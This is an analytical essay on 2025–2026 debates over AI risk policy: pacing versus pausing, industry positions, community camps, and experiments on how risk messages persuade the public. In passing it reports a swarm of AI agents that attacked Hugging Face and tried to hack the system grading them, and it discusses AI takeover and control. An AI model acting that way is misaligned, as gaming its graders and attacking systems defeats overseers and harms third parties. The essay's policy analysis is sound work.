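Two widely read publications from April 2025 gave opposite accounts of the coming decade. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy gradually.

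That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) set out eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

Much of the statement concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper. Both sides support the following policies, whether or not such AI is close:

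- Invest in alignment research, but also develop ways of controlling AI systems that would work even if alignment fails.
- Don't let current AI systems run critical systems on their own, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Require developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors test systems during and after training, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
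- Build enough expertise inside government to follow what the industry is doing.
- Help useful AI products spread through the economy.
- Watch for any company that is making rapid progress in secret.

The two sides still disagree about several forecasts.

| Question | "AI 2027" authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon; people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
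| What happens once AI automates AI research? | Capabilities improve very rapidly | Other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, hold progress back |
| Do high test scores mean that AI can do the job? | Some tests are important evidence about the automation of AI research | Largely not |
| Can people control AI without solving alignment? | Only while it is fairly weak | Other controls will do much of the work |

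The two sides agreed on policy partly because they agreed about facts. When they signed the statement, both expected AI to remain a normal technology until strong AGI, which they thought would probably arrive no earlier than 2029. They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis casts doubt on that last forecast, although a mathematician shared the credit with the AI model.

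The policies also have fairly small downsides. In the decision model, smaller downsides lower the threshold for supporting a policy, so someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely can still support an audit. That reasoning doesn't extend to a moratorium, which isn't on the list.

### If one side turned out to be right

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right and AI spreads slowly over decades, the agreement would probably survive, because auditors, whistleblowers and informed officials would still be useful against ordinary failures and misuse. Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors on "AI 2027" would also have less reason to ask for anything stronger.

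If strong AGI arrived within a few years, both sides could still defend every item on the list, but by the reasoning in "AI 2027" the list would be far too short. "AI 2027" predicts that other controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman, leaving alignment as the only protection, and both sides agree that nobody has solved alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would have little basis for resisting stronger measures, because they accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed.

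The agreement is most likely to break down before anyone knows which forecast is right. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies. AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects the idea that policymakers can give low priority to "speculative" or distant risks. The organisation, whose members wrote "AI 2027", would want governments to act before strong AGI exists, while its opponents would want more evidence first.

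In 2026, both sides saw a case for limiting some AI development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) calls it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. Narayanan, writing in September, saw no sign that superintelligence was close, but he also called full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human guidance, an important target for regulation. He thinks people can stay in control as long as the research process needs them at enough points, and full automation would end that need.

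The two sides now agree that fully automated AI research needs special rules, but for different reasons and with different expectations. Sceptics can easily accept rules that apply only once research is fully automated, because they expect that to be far off. The agreement could therefore break down when somebody has to decide whether a company has reached that point.

Narayanan and Lifland's team already interpret the same kind of evidence differently. Anthropic has published figures on how much of its research work AI can do at various levels of automation. Lifland and colleagues extend the trend and project an AI system that can replace the best human researchers by late 2027. Narayanan replies that AI can take over tasks without automating the whole process, and that automating the process would not necessarily speed up progress. He points to software companies that still need human engineers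 and have become only moderately faster, even though AI now writes nearly all their code. This precedent is useful, but research might have fewer tasks that only people can do, and Narayanan acknowledges that it is no guarantee.

### The slowdown plans of autumn 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic and many other safety advocates had so far asked governments for modest measures, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, because these "felt like all that was possible", even though they were not enough. His earlier requests also reflected his beliefs about feasibility, so they understated what he thought the danger called for.

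By September Amodei wanted much more. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

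Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments. Third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately.

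He says that pacing doesn't mean halting, and he still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. He argues that models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In terms of the decision model, he thinks a pause in 2023 would have removed only a small share of the risk, whereas an extra year or two now could remove a lot. Someone could share his estimate of the danger in both years and still disagree about how much a pause would reduce it.

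*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law based on five principles, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons of different kinds. The first is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which combines a forecast that they would carry on during a halt with a judgement about how bad that would be. The second is that AI has great benefits, which count against a halt. The third is a factual claim that AI can be built safely. Amodei treats this claim as a crux, writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

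Anthropic also took some steps on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. The law Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), who relays a Reuters report.

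The difference matters if progress is fast. Suppose a company trains such a model every 90 days and does no other research while it waits. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 16%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 67% to 100%. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because the researchers could keep using the previous model.

OpenAI's position was close to Amodei's. Huamani reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) that the company had called for mandatory national safety requirements a few days before Amodei's September essay. OpenAI also wanted international methods for deciding when development should "slow or stop", and agreed to admit outside evaluators. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be.

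Other company leaders objected to different parts of the plan:

- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that each company already has the responsibility and the incentive to develop AI safely, partly because it would be liable for harm.
- Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, said that market forces were enough and that no new laws were needed.
- Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing and outside evaluators, but didn't want a handful of organisations to control the process.
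- Elon Musk supported a slowdown but doubted that government officials knew enough to judge new models. He suggested that competitors review each other's.

Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree about how competition affects safety. Amodei thinks commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom, while Zuckerberg thinks a company's own interests will make it careful. This disagreement is factual. A record of how often companies delay models when a rival is close behind would help settle it. Nadella's objection is more about who should have power, so it would remain even if everyone agreed on the right speed.

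Pacing also drew support from people who want AI to advance quickly. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues that slower development can lead to faster progress, with the slogan "smooth AI is fast AI". Someone who wants superintelligence as soon as possible could therefore support the same plan as someone who dreads it.

### Those who want a halt

Others think pacing is not enough. Lifland and colleagues would ideally like the whole industry to pause and governments to then reach an international agreement, because they don't expect companies to have aligned an AI that can do their research for them by the time they build it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

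Christiano and Amodei give warnings for the same period of 6 to 12 months. Amodei warns about a destructive network of hijacked computers, while Christiano warns about AI taking control. Both expect serious trouble soon, but calling them both "alarmed" hides their disagreement over how bad it could get and how much safety work companies can do while they keep training.

At the opposite pole, some people would accept a large risk to avoid strong regulation, which is a disagreement about values. Reece (2026) quotes a writer at the newsletter Stratechery who finds a global regulatory regime for intelligence so off-putting that they would rather "roll the dice". The writer adds that "surviving isn't everything" because living freely also counts for a lot.

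Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, disagreed with many people around her about such questions and wrote down some of the disagreements in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026).

| Grace's view | The view she opposes | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation | Excessive or badly designed rules are a major danger | Mainly values, given an estimate of the risk |
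| A halt would probably not last for an extremely long time | Society might never restart AI development | Feasibility belief |
| Involving the public is not very dangerous | The public could react in wild and unpredictable ways | Communication, based on a belief about audiences |

Grace calls the first point an obvious pragmatic fact, but it depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much delaying AI's benefits matters. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and expects AI to cure major diseases could reject it without a mistake in reasoning. Grace adds that badly designed rules will very often just slow AI down by accident, which she would welcome. This is a factual claim, and it would be false if the rules moved development to less careful companies.

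In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) disagrees with her second point, arguing that AI progress depends on huge investment, which a pause would interrupt. In wolajacy's view, investors scare easily, so investment would be hard to restart, and only the slow, long-run improvement of computer chips would remain. This argument supports a long delay better than a permanent end, because cheaper chips would eventually make AI research affordable again. AI funding also recovered after earlier slumps in the 1970s and around 1990.

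But wolajacy also separately judges that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Grace compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. The comparison works only if the present danger is as obvious as a fire. If wolajacy came to share Grace's forecast that a halt would end, the judgement about never developing superintelligence would no longer matter to the argument. If a halt might be permanent, the two could still disagree about whether to accept that risk.

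Campaigners' choice of audience depends on the third point. Grace wants to explain the harms of unchecked AI development to the general public. Someone who agrees with her about those harms may prefer to brief officials in private, fearing that public anger will produce bad laws. The two could check whether it did so in past campaigns on technology, even if neither would change their mind about AI.

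### One community, two camps?

In an October 2025 post called "Which side of the AI safety community are you in?", the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark divided the community into two camps. People in Camp A say superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better for their own company or country to build it first. People in Camp B say nobody should race to build it.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply from the same period, divides the work, rather than the people, into two plans. Plan 1 is to get countries to stop the race so that humanity can build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. People who think alignment is very hard tend to work on Plan 1, while people who think alignment is easier than international agreement tend to work on Plan 2. Working on one plan doesn't require opposing the other. Someone who thinks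 Plan 1 is very unlikely to work can still say publicly that it would be good if it did.

The post also argues that Plan 2 receives much more money. If so, an extra donation to Plan 1 might do more good, even by the estimates of a donor who has more hope for Plan 2. One commenter agreed that how neglected a plan is should count for more than its chances, but said that by the same reasoning, if everyone worked on a treaty, some people should prepare for its failure.

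Another commenter pointed out a conflict between the two plans. If people working on Plan 2 believe they are the most likely to build superintelligence safely, they will want to stay ahead, which speeds up the race that Plan 1 is meant to stop. The plans are compatible for an academic who studies AI control, but much less so for a company that has to keep building stronger models to pay for its safety research. Amodei thinks a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, but he acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field.

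Participants in the discussion also listed questions that might explain who chooses which plan:

- Can developers keep an AI willing to accept correction, perhaps by stopping at a safe level of capability?
- How likely is a sudden jump in AI's abilities?
- Would an AI with imperfect goals care about people even slightly, and so spare them?
- Would a long pause become unstable, or create a bureaucracy that prevents sensible work on AI?
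- Would an AI that replaced humanity have moral value of its own?

The first three are factual questions about AI, the fourth is about feasibility, and the last is partly about consciousness and partly about values. People could answer them in many combinations, so there is good reason to doubt that there are only two camps.

The slowdown debate is another example. Amodei rejects a halt, as Camp A does, but asks for legal limits on the speed of development. Lifland and colleagues prefer a pause but would rather have substantial pacing than nothing. Tegmark's question still helps campaigners learn who will support a ban, but it is a poor way to find out what people believe.

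### Did the events of 2026 bring the plans closer?

The forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* changed quickly. METR's evaluators had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

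They now think that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected this milestone soonest, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. Their various methods produce dates for it between February 2027 and mid-2028, but most of these methods rely on data about a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

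Mowshowitz puts the chance of the first milestone in 2027 slightly below 50%, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Yet he reaches a similar practical conclusion, that people need more time, because he has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if somebody builds it in 2027. He also says that a plan shouldn't depend on everything happening in 2027, because without a fallback it would fail if progress took longer. In this case, a moderate difference in forecasts makes little difference to strategy.

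Among people who were already worried, plans moved closer together. Amodei went from transparency laws in June to a proposed speed limit in November, and Lifland and colleagues list pacing as an acceptable alternative to a pause. Narayanan quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement should wait until it is safe. These three parties and Narayanan himself have quite different forecasts, but all want some restriction on the same activity. They may have different restrictions in mind. A company could satisfy a waiting period and then proceed, while a pause would last until safety research had caught up.

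The security incidents may have helped by changing what seemed politically possible. In the discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, one participant had suggested that support for a serious pause might be impossible until people saw frightening demonstrations. After the attack on Hugging Face, the heads of several rival companies backed a coordinated slowdown within days of one another. This only partly fits the prediction, because most of them ruled out a halt.

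Opposition hardened at the same time. Zuckerberg and Huang rejected coordination, and Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a sudden campaign against people who warn about AI. These opponents thought the incidents either didn't show what Amodei believed they did or didn't justify new rules. The events narrowed the gap between pacing and pausing, but not the gap between those two positions and doing nothing new, which may have widened.

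### Do positions follow interests?

A simpler explanation is that people favour whatever benefits their employers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. Rules that make it harder for competitors to catch up can benefit a leading company. In his newsletter on the same subject, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay the share sale.

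Later events fit this suspicion too. Lotz notes that Amodei's second essay came out less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, and Parekh reports that the share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may not have expected the plan to be expensive, or they may have thought it would prevent a disaster or harsher laws. A single morning's trading can't show which.

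Huang's position also matches his company's interests, since a slowdown could reduce demand for chips. Other positions match less well. By Karpf's account, Anthropic was beating OpenAI, so self-interest should have led OpenAI to oppose rules that might preserve Anthropic's lead, but OpenAI supported them, as did Musk. OpenAI may have wanted to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face attack, or to slow the leader because it was behind. But if interests can explain support from both leaders and followers, they predict very little, and a critic can test the explanation only by saying in advance which companies should support which rules.

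Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than essays are. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay sets Anthropic back if its rivals keep going, but less than a halt would have, and the company chose how long it would last. Karpf makes a similar point about outside evaluators, arguing that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank, while evaluators who can only report what they find have no such power. That objection would be sound even if Amodei's motives were perfect, and a law with penalties would answer it.

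Johnston reports that critics describe warnings about AI as a paid influence campaign, and argues that industry insiders with their own reasons for avoiding regulation are promoting this criticism. He also accepts that well-funded groups are spreading the warnings. Because both sides have financial backing, knowing who funds them doesn't favour either side's conclusion.

In the discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, one participant listed biases, apart from financial interest, that could draw people to AI companies, including the desire to be important, to have some control over events, and to avoid looking strange in front of friends. The same participant thought that these biases exist alongside sincere disagreement. Some people hear the whole argument that alignment is hard, understand each step, and still don't find it convincing.

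Neither Narayanan nor the "AI 2027" forecasters run a company that sells AI models, yet they disagree about whether to pause. Both sides do have reputations to protect, since each is known for a particular forecast. The "AI 2027" forecasters have nevertheless moved theirs in both directions. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published the scenario, and had slipped to 2030, 2035 and 2033 by the time of the joint statement. The evidence of late 2026 then made them expect rapid progress sooner again. Narayanan (2026) likewise acknowledges in *What will be left for us to work on?* that a sudden break in progress, for example through recursive self-improvement, could overturn his view.

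## Whether wording changes minds, and the argument over candour

Disagreements about how to discuss AI risk often rest on predictions about listeners. Some critics predict that talk of extinction will make people forget the harm AI already does. Some campaigners expect the public to respond only to dangers that affect them personally, such as threats to their jobs and children, while others think officials respond well to blunt warnings. These are factual claims, and experiments can test some of them.

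### Does talk of extinction distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the first prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

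Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
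|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the last three rows would show falls. The only fall was in the second experiment, where participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and didn't recur in the third experiment, which was larger. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a safer conclusion than their title's.

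The participants also rated each danger separately, so they could worry about all of them at once. A legislature has limited time and can't give every danger its full attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the experiments to show that the distraction claim is untrue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets them more narrowly, as evidence against distraction in individual minds that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The narrower interpretation is right, because critics who make the distraction claim have mostly complained about institutions.

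### Laws, money and the critics' case

In late 2023, a few months after a wave of front-page warnings about extinction, an analyst who works in AI governance checked public data for signs that the warnings had distracted from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The Ford Foundation gave her Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. Advocates who focus on present harms also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

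Some evidence, however, suggested that concern about existential risk crowds out attention to present harms. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The analyst thought this evidence was weak, because the organisers had said that other international bodies were already dealing with present harms.

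The analyst also used a statistical model to estimate how searches about existential risk affected searches about other AI topics. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League seemed to rise and interest in copyright seemed to fall, both by modest amounts. The model assumes that no unmeasured event drove several kinds of search at once, and the analyst admits that this is unrealistic. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* similarly argues that the investment boom is not good evidence that worry about extinction attracts money, because ChatGPT's release probably caused the boom, which then made people more worried.

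Groups working on present harms might still have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. The analyst, who acknowledged being closer to the people who worry about extinction, called each kind of evidence weak on its own.

The critics' best-known statement is a June 2023 editorial in Nature. The AI Now Institute, a New York organisation that studies the social consequences of AI, republished part of it. Nature complained that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which brings tech firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also made the familiar complaint that executives dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, who directs AI Now, said letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

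Neither complaint depends on readers forgetting about bias, so the headline experiments don't refute them. The slowdown proposals of 2026 are some evidence against the first complaint, because fear of losing control led several company heads to ask for legal limits. The proposals fit the second complaint better, since those company heads also led the discussion of what the limits should be.

People still argue that talk of AI risk distracts from other problems, sometimes ones unrelated to AI. In *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*, Prideaux (2026) describes neighbours excitedly discussing a 10% chance of extinction from AI while floods in Nepal went almost unnoticed.

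The analyst eventually decided that the dispute over whether extinction risk distracts from other causes was drawing attention away from the main question, which is how large the risks are. If the risk of extinction is minuscule, it deserves no attention, and if it is large, it deserves attention even if other causes then get less. On this view, people who agreed about the risks would have nothing left to argue about.

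That is mostly right, but some disputes would remain even if people agreed on the risks. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why 26% of the American public rejected a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common reason, which 36% of them mentioned, was that other problems matter more. Some of these people probably think extinction is very unlikely, but others may accept the risk and still put climate change first. Two people who both put the risk at 5% could also disagree about whether executives should lead the discussion.

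### Which messages move people

Campaigners want to know which dangers will make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, but ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

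This method produces a ranking, so some theme has to come last even if every message works. It can't show whether anyone became more worried or more willing to support a law. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been neutral. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical interest in the answer, but no obvious reason to prefer one theme.

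Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor result: people avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The message test didn't check any of these. The 1983 film *The Day After*, which helped turn opinion against nuclear weapons, looks like a counterexample, but Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If that reply is right, talk of AI catastrophe should become more persuasive after real incidents.

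Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, measured more directly whether people were willing to act, in a randomised British trial of 3,467 adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, reports scores of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for human extinction. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the others against it, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

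Messages about extinction came last in both countries, but the top message differed. Messages about jobs did best in the American test, which included no environmental messages, and were middling in the British one. The lab acknowledged in its appeal for funding, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that succeed in controlled settings may fail in real campaigns.

The founder's post supports the British result with a comparison. About 300 people attended the largest protest yet by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, while over 1,800 people signed a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition is much easier than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. The post also says that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI won public support from more than a hundred British parliamentarians by warning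 of catastrophic risk. An argument that does poorly with the public may therefore still persuade legislators.

These tests compare messages with different content, one about jobs and one about extinction, so strictly speaking they don't test framing. Anil Menon and a co-author, Zhang, came closer by changing a single detail. In March 2024 they told different groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that the groups did not differ significantly in how alarmed they were. Social Change Lab had found that people act on harms that are already happening, but the near and distant harms it compared also differed in many other ways. Telling people that a danger is close may have little effect if they can't already see it.

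A single message can also cover both present and future dangers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which Americans turned a dial to show their reactions to messages. One message that worked with both conservatives and liberals started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. Its success suggests that campaigners don't have to choose between present harms and extinction, although focus groups are too small to represent the public.

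In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, and wording affected the size of the majority more than whether there was one. In Britain, *UK Compass* found only one message that appealed to supporters of both the Green Party and the right-wing Reform UK: regulation would rein in billionaires' power over technology. A voter persuaded by that message may have no opinion about superintelligence.

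Evidence that messages change beliefs about extinction itself is weaker. In a small pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of participants said that about three minutes of reading had made them more concerned. These were self-reports, and people who have just read a warning may give the answer they think the organisers want. Field randomly assigned short texts to AI experts, and the experts' concern barely changed.

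Even a real change in concern may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) covers two experiments in which AI models tried to persuade 14,779 people to change their opinions, sign petitions or give to charity. It reports that the models changed both attitudes and behaviour, but that their effects on the two did not correlate. The messages came from a chatbot in conversation, so the result may not apply to leaflets or speeches, but a campaigner who wants signatures should measure those rather than changes in opinion.

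### The case for speaking plainly

Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in 2025 that people who fear AI takeover should tell officials so, without apology. He thinks many of them talk about AI-assisted bioweapons instead because superintelligence sounds too strange. In his experience, officials are often willing to hear about the larger danger. He suspects speakers mistake their own embarrassment for a bad reception, and he says they haven't given an idea a fair test if they present it as shameful.

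He also thinks the substitution uses up meetings that could have covered the main danger and alienates people who also fear superintelligence but dislike other kinds of regulation. It also makes speakers less believable, in his view, if they discuss only bioweapons this year and then say next year that everyone may die. He thinks even the word "risk" can be too weak, and compares using it to suggesting a discussion of "gravity risks" in a car speeding towards a cliff, instead of shouting "stop".

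Soares and Shlegeris disagreed about how this applied to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares would have preferred a bill that openly addressed extinction. He recalled thinking that such a bill would be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he said hindsight might have affected his memory. Shlegeris thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and that the actual bill would have reduced the risk of AI takeover. Their disagreement was partly about strategy, since Soares gave more weight to public debate and Shlegeris to getting a useful law.

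Soares's evidence comes from his own meetings, including a dinner in Washington in late 2024, after which other guests told him they were surprised at how well plain speaking had worked. Shlegeris replied that the story shows which beliefs officials will accept, not how people should express them. He also thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that congressional staff had already been receptive in the summer of 2023, and that blunt speakers had helped change the atmosphere. Neither explanation can be confirmed without comparing these meetings to similar ones in which somebody spoke cautiously.

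Another reply was that people who sound hesitant may be uncertain rather than timid. One participant, writing as someone who puts the danger at 25%, said they couldn't honestly just call for AI development to stop, because some ways of stopping would make matters worse. They compared such a call to that of Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's rule without knowing what would replace it. This hesitation comes from a belief about what is feasible, so more courage wouldn't remove it.

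However, another participant noticed that many such people do wish development would stop, but tell outsiders only that stopping is a naive strategy. Someone else admitted to having done this. A speaker can be candid without overstating their confidence by saying both that they would stop AI development if they could and that they doubt a particular plan would work.

### What experiments could settle

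Most of the claims in the argument over candour are factual, but existing trials test few of them.

| Claim | Possible test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Officials respond well to plain talk of extinction | Give randomly chosen officials a briefing on extinction or on bioweapons and compare what they do | Soares's meetings and ControlAI's campaign, without comparison groups |
| Confident speakers persuade more than hesitant ones | Vary only the confidence of the same speech | Not tested in the message trials |
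| Extreme claims cost credibility | Have listeners hear a strong or mild claim, then return later with a modest one | Critics' predictions about the book and its title |
| Hesitant speakers are timid | Compare their public statements with their own anonymous forecasts | Conflicting anecdotes |
| Plain speech widens what politicians will discuss | Compare legislatures before and after sustained campaigns | Soares and Shlegeris interpret the same change differently |

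The third test could prove either side wrong. Critics of the book expect very strong claims to discredit everyone in AI safety, while Soares expects substituting milder ones to damage trust. Both could be right about different audiences.

The message trials count against putting extinction first in a leaflet for the general public. They are much weaker evidence about a conversation with a legislator who has an hour and can ask questions. They also can't settle whether it is honest to campaign on a concern that isn't your main one. Trippenbach and colleagues propose to mobilise people around jobs and children, and to use the resulting pressure to win wider measures against AI risk. Someone who cares about jobs can do this honestly. Soares would object if the speaker mentioned jobs only because jobs poll well, and better poll results wouldn't answer his objection.

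Staff at the AI Now Institute give similar advice for a different reason. In the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, they say they want the public to see AI as something that affects "people's material lives". Those effects are their main concern, so a leaflet about them could be candid if it came from AI Now but evasive if it came from someone who mostly fears extinction.

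### What listeners add to a statement

Plain speech can still mislead if listeners draw conclusions that the speaker didn't intend. The AI researcher Richard Ngo discusses this in *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (2023), using a distinction that Chris Leong developed from the work of John Nerst. Under decoupling norms, a speaker can ask listeners to judge whether a claim is true without considering its implications. Listeners who follow contextualising norms expect the speaker to address those implications, and may treat silence about them as evasion.

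For example, a philosopher might say that a child's accidental death is worse than an old person's murder, all else equal. Other philosophers would not take this as permission to kill old people to save children, but some listeners in a political debate would. Ngo thinks policy discussions mostly work this way, partly for good reasons. Speakers can use true statements to encourage stereotypes, or use hypothetical questions to steer a debate while claiming only to be curious.

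In a 2023 article in *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large AI training runs. He was describing deterrence, in which a credible threat is supposed to make fighting unnecessary, but some readers misread him as recommending a nuclear war.

People who discussed Ngo's post disagreed about what caused the misreading. One suggested that most readers can't keep two claims and the connection between them in mind, so they hear "X would imply Y" as "X and Y". Another replied that people follow such sentences when they find X believable, but refuse to think about Y when they consider X impossible. On that account, someone who is sure that superintelligence will never exist may seem to misunderstand an argument about its consequences when they actually disagree about the facts. A third said the misreading was avoidable, since five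 minutes' thought would have shown which sentence was likely to be misread.

Some readers may have understood Yudkowsky and still disagreed with him. One commenter attributed much of the anger to disagreement about how far governments should go to slow AI down. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely has good reason to reject even a small added risk of nuclear war, and explaining deterrence would not change their mind.

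Ngo's account also gives cautious speakers a partial defence against Soares. If a political audience would need a page of caveats to understand a statement correctly, leaving it out may be reasonable, and Ngo does not consider this dishonest. The defence is weaker when the omitted statement is the speaker's main reason for talking to that audience.

Zack Davis, a writer on LessWrong, objects that the two sets of norms are a false choice, because everybody expects some context. If a guest asks where the washing machine is and the host says "by the stairs", the guest assumes it works. A host who knows it is broken misleads the guest with a true sentence. Davis thinks the real disagreement is about which context is relevant, and that people tend to find context relevant when it helps their own side. He imagines two rival political groups whose members demand a disclaimer only when a statistic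 reflects badly on their own supporters.

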